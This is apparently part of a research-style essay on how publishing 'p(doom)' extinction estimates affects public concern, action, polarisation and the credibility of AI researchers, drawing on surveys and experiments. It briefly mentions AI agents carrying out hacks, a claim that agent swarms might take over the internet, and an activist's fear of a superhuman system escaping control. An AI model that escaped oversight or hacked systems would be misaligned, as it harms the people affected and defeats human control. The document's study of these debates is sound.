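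These results cannot show how a headline number affects an audience, because the people surveyed heard an hour of talk and discussion and then gave a probability as their answer. They had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No control group heard a different talk or none at all, so the study cannot rule out that some people changed their answers because they guessed what the organisers hoped to find. Soares and Kestin, who wrote up the results, acknowledge this possible social pressure, though the survey was anonymous. The second survey came straight after the event, so it cannot show how long the change lasted.

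### Who mentions AI without prompting?

For its question about priorities, the Harvard survey used the sentence from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In July 2023, 70% of a sample of American voters agreed with that sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Agreeing with a sentence someone else has written is easy, and it doesn't show that respondents had already been thinking about the subject.

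Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities used an open-ended question to ask 1,452 British adults for the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events with 25%. In a smaller survey with a similar open-ended question, 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

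When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI, nearly twice as many as wrote it down a year later. The list's effect may be even larger than this, because YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, while most of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may never think of AI until they see it on a list, and that others may think of it but worry about looking silly. If many people are worried about looking silly, a well-known researcher who gives a probability in public could help by making concern about AI respectable, whatever the figure is.

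People also give surprisingly high probabilities when asked. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would not have seemed especially high to many of these people. His estimate covered a much shorter period, but they may have been more surprised that someone in his job agreed with them.

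Even the 9% was partly prompted, because the question had already brought up extinction. An open question about the country's most important problems would probably produce fewer mentions of AI as a threat to human survival. The survey is also two years older than the events of September 2026. A Gallup poll from March 2026 can't show whether Americans name AI among their worries, although SmarterArticles cites it as newer evidence that they don't, because it asked about 16 fixed topics and AI wasn't one of them. Repeating the British question would be a much better way to find out whether Coxon and Hubinger changed what comes to mind.

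### From concern to action

Making people more worried changes what they do, but usually not by much. In 2014, Paschal Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton combined hundreds of experimental tests and found that raising people's sense of risk increased their intention to act by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and their actual behaviour by 0.23. In the imaginary pairs used above, the more worried person would do more in about 56% of cases. The effects were largest when people also came to believe that a remedy would work and that they could carry it out.

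Much of that research concerned health, where one person can stop smoking or put on sunscreen and benefit directly. A reader who is frightened of superintelligence can write to a politician or join a campaign, but can't reduce the danger much alone. Worry may well affect behaviour less for AI than for health.

In the Yahoo News survey of October 2025, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots considered them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles treats chatbot use by people who fear AI as a sign that their belief is shallow. That may be right, but giving up a chatbot would do very little to prevent extinction, so someone who sincerely fears it might reasonably keep using one. The article also notes that public concern about smoking, same-sex marriage and plastic in the oceans produced paid campaigners, lobbying and lawsuits. Those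 movements took years to build, so a few weeks in the autumn of 2026 are too short for a fair comparison.

If people act mainly when they can see a remedy, a bare p(doom) is a poor way to get them to act. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" describes only a threat. Nora's longer version, in which the risk is about one in eight if governments allow superintelligence and close to zero if they ban it, also includes a remedy, but not a way to achieve it. An experiment could also test whether the longer version would persuade more people to ask for a ban.

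## Effects on other concerns, group identity and credibility

A p(doom) that led more people to ask for a ban could still do harm in other ways. The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. In June 2023 the editors of Nature asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risks, quotes them as adding that "fearmongering narratives" were not constructive. Their complaint assumes that attention is limited, so that a parliament that spends a day on superintelligence has one day fewer for biased software.

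### Do present harms lose out?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants five headlines about AI catastrophes. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. The catastrophe headlines changed the ratings as follows:

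| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

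Results marked with an asterisk could be due to chance, after correcting for the dozens of hypotheses in the study. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only figure here that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment showed a small rise instead. Its published p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. Participants in June also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe.

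A participant in Hoes and Gilardi's study could rate both dangers eight out of ten, but an editor has to choose which one to lead with. The study also didn't compare headlines with and without a percentage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the study's result as evidence that individual readers aren't distracted, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

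In late 2023, after the first wave of extinction headlines, a writer on an online forum looked for some of those effects. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Funders of work on present harms had not withdrawn. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. When searches for existential risk rose, searches for AI critics and their organisations mostly showed no clear change, though interest in copyright fell somewhat.

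The writer did find one sign of crowding out. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The writer, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, admits that each piece of evidence is weak. Grants that grew might have grown faster without the extinction headlines, and nobody counted the hours that legislators or editors spent on each subject.

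*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of money into AI than talk of extinction, which critics sometimes blame. The paper offers the same explanation for the worry about AI. It accepts that speakers could distract people from current harms by playing them down while describing future systems, and that executives could do so by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

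Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent example in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, the follow-up to their reissued essay on p(doom). They complain that the summer's hacks by AI agents got only "a smattering of headlines", far fewer than Coxon's resignation. They give no count, but the contrast is believable. However, it doesn't show that Coxon drew attention away from the hacks, because coverage of them was already thin before he posted anything. Many articles about him then mentioned the Hugging Face hack, so his warning probably brought the hacks more attention.

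Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the most important issue in Gallup's polling. That may have begun to change in September. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes the political analyst David Shor's finding that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In Shor's figures, 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses, so concern about extinction had hardly displaced concern about jobs.

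### P(doom) as a badge

Isaac King, who wants people to retire the term p(doom), thinks it has become a sign of group membership. He writes that people worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and that some give a high figure to show they belong. Opponents can then call them all "doomers" and use one person's bad argument to dismiss the rest. He calls this speculation, based on many arguments on Twitter. A commenter replied that believing AI may kill everyone sets a person apart far more than using the term does. King answered that people react to short phrases more than to ideas, giving the example that some people who reject the label "effective altruist" still try to give to effective charities.

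Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks AI researchers for sorting themselves into the "under 10% guy" and the "50+ guy", and suggests that somebody has probably picked 27% just to stand out. More seriously, a forum user complains that people with a high p(doom) tell each other to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. If that is common, each side stops hearing from the people most likely to correct it. Field's survey found two clusters of researchers with opposing views of AI, but it can't show whether p(doom) figures helped to separate them.

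A number that marks group identity would do more harm if it also divided voters by party. In Politico's September poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, took this as a sign of close agreement between the two sides. They differed more in the share who saw at least a moderate risk, which was 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters. The gap on whether to pause AI development was a little wider, at 44% to 58%. One poll can't show whether the parties are moving apart.

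Politicians were further apart than voters. Trump called the fears a hoax, while Sanders proposed a ban. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum post by a veteran of left-wing campaigns, warns that AI risk is almost inevitably becoming a left-right issue and that this would cause a lot of trouble. Some Republicans are trying to prevent that. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviews Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a couple who are bringing conservatives, parents and faith leaders into the campaign. Brendan helped to build the Tea Party movement. Shapira asks him for his p(doom) within the first eight minutes, and the question does not seem to put either of them off, but guests on a show called Doom Debates have presumably already accepted the jargon.

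### Are they selling something?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Others think the companies want to hide more immediate harms, or to bring in rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as concerned, and that many executives gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Those early warnings are good evidence that the executives' concern came before their commercial interest, but an executive who mentions a probability today may still care how it affects investors.

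Critics also disagree about what the companies would gain. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory that the companies' leaders want to slow AI down to spend less on the race. Zvi writes that the companies discourage employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through social pressure, and that the most worried often resign to speak. A company that wanted to use fear as advertising would presumably encourage employees to discuss the risk. The pressure can't silence everyone, since Hubinger posted his estimate while running a research team at Anthropic.

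Some of those who warned about AI gave up jobs or money. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already moving too fast. People who speak up also attract abuse. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes long threads on X that claim to expose them as agents of a left-wing or globalist campaign, and argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks. He concedes that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings too.

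Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity but little evidence that a 10% estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people in the public debate treat the warnings as either true or a trick, and hardly ever consider that they might be honest but mistaken. A researcher's sacrifice also doesn't show that his employer is trustworthy. The forum post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* says that ordinary people "smell a rat" when those two raise the subject, and that this has turned some of them against AI safety altogether.

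### The contagion of fear

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, thinks the warnings are irresponsible even if the people who give them are sincere. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confesses to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a room where students were writing term papers and shouted that a computer virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When Cantrill and his friends admitted it was a prank, some of the students didn't believe them.

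He draws two lessons from it. The first is that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because outsiders have to trust them. The second is that fear spreads faster than evidence, until the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls this second process an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

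Cantrill's comparison is unfair in one respect, because he knew there was no virus, while Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He also attributes the 10% to Coxon as well as Hubinger, and makes it more frightening by applying it to a newborn who might not reach middle school. His request for evidence is reasonable, though. Coxon mentioned biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure without explaining how either could kill everyone. On a podcast quoted by Willison (2026), Cantrill asks for a biologist to "weigh in", because a vague threat leaves listeners to fill in the details with fear. A percentage doesn't explain how the harm would happen. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) prefer to argue from recorded incidents, which they think call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

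### Do people give up?

A frightening number could also persuade people that nothing can be done, and people who see no remedy are less likely to act. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon doesn't tell the public what to do. Despair can also become a test of loyalty among people committed to the cause. An OpenAI employee warns of this in a forum post, comparing it to climate activism, where anyone who isn't depressed is assumed not to take the problem seriously enough.

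Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) shows what the belief can do to people's plans. Its reporter joined a couple of dozen people from the AI world at a picnic between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents, was having doubts about doing a PhD. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Elliot Callender, who organises protests, now crosses the road in front of moving cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. His sum works only if he expects a short life. Treating a hit as fatal, the break-even point is

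10 seconds ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000,000) = 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years.

If Callender has 50 years left, he should wait for the cars to pass, but if he has only five, he should cross without waiting. Yet he has hardly given up. He demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month and plans to spend the rest of his life trying to prevent extinction. People who have despaired are unlikely to attend a picnic about slowing AI down, so the picnic can't show how common despair is.

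In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause, which suggests that many people in the wider public still have hope, since few would ask for a pause if they thought it was useless. The 17% who consider destruction almost certain are more likely to have lost hope. Pollsters could check by asking this group whether they think anything would help, and whether the fear affects their sleep, savings or plans for children.

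### If nothing happens by 2036

If humanity is still here in September 2036, many people will say that Hubinger was wrong. He will not have been, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction also gives a 90% chance of survival. Suppose a listener today thinks it equally likely that the true ten-year risk is 10% or 0.1%. After ten safe years, the probability that the 10% figure was right should be

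0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%.

It started at 50% and has fallen only slightly, so survival is very weak evidence against him. For a forecaster who had said 95%, the same calculation gives about 5%.

The public is unlikely to do this calculation. Everyone who said 10% will seem wrong at the same moment, whereas about one in ten well-judged 10% forecasts of unrelated events comes true. Some audiences may judge the forecast before 2036, because several news reports gave Hubinger's deadline as the end of this decade.

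Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms make later warnings somewhat less effective. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. In 2015 the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to use forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Frequent false alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow the advice. When the forecast included a probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

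The last result is encouraging for anyone who gives a percentage, because listeners can infer from "10%" that the disaster probably won't happen, which they can't infer from "AI will kill us all." But the comparison is loose, because people salting roads can learn over many nights how good the forecasts are, while a warning of extinction has a deadline years away and no record of earlier cases.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* recalls predictions of a "computer-induced apocalypse" in 2000, when many programs could not handle the new date. It criticizes such talk for making a repairable fault seem beyond human control, though the repairs took a great deal of work. After a quiet New Year, ordinary people couldn't easily tell whether the repairs had succeeded or the danger had been exaggerated. If governments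 slow AI and nothing terrible happens, the people who called for the slowdown will face the same doubt.

### A bigger tent

When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that "p(doom) culture" puts superintelligence at the centre of AI safety and so works against a broader idea of it. Their follow-up starts by agreeing with the other side that governments neglect rare disasters. A good example is the response to a 2019 report from a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. The warning came before COVID and had far better evidence behind it than any p(doom), but most governments still didn't prepare, so good numbers evidently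 don't guarantee action.

They see AI as something that makes existing dangers worse. They think even Amodei's claim that swarms of agents might take over the whole internet deserves study, because security experts have long neglected the chance that one failure will set off many others. They also count slow damage, such as chatbots taking readers away from news sites. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms.

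Some people inside the movement want a broader appeal for tactical reasons. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a report that found most advocacy "disconnected from broader public energy", although quiet work with governments had helped produce Biden's order and Britain's AI Security Institute. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers. Campaigners can begin with that figure without mentioning extinction.

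Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI rejects this advice. He reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that his group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 came to support its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be easier to persuade, and signing up is much easier than passing a law. But the result is better than critics of extinction-first campaigning would have predicted. In Washington, according to Zvi, Nate Soares arranged a meeting with one representative after Coxon's resignation, and about six ended up attending, asking how much time was left and what to do. Alfour's figures support talking about extinction, but they don't show that doing so requires a percentage.

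Others in the field worry that an alliance of people with different aims will backfire. Shapira doubts that protests against data centres will lead to limits on superintelligence quickly enough, but the Steinhausers think the protests build the necessary coalition. Much of this depends on how large people think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 0.01% loses little by working on hacking and pandemics first, while someone who puts it at 20% may support that work too but still think it leaves out the main danger.

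At the San Francisco picnic, Gunasekaran called safety an engineering problem and Callender strongly disagreed. She supports international cooperation to slow the race and thinks the hacks already recorded are enough to justify it. He wants a complete stop because he expects a single escape by a superhuman system to end everything. Both could back a treaty to slow AI down, but that agreement might end if its drafters had to choose between slowing and stopping.
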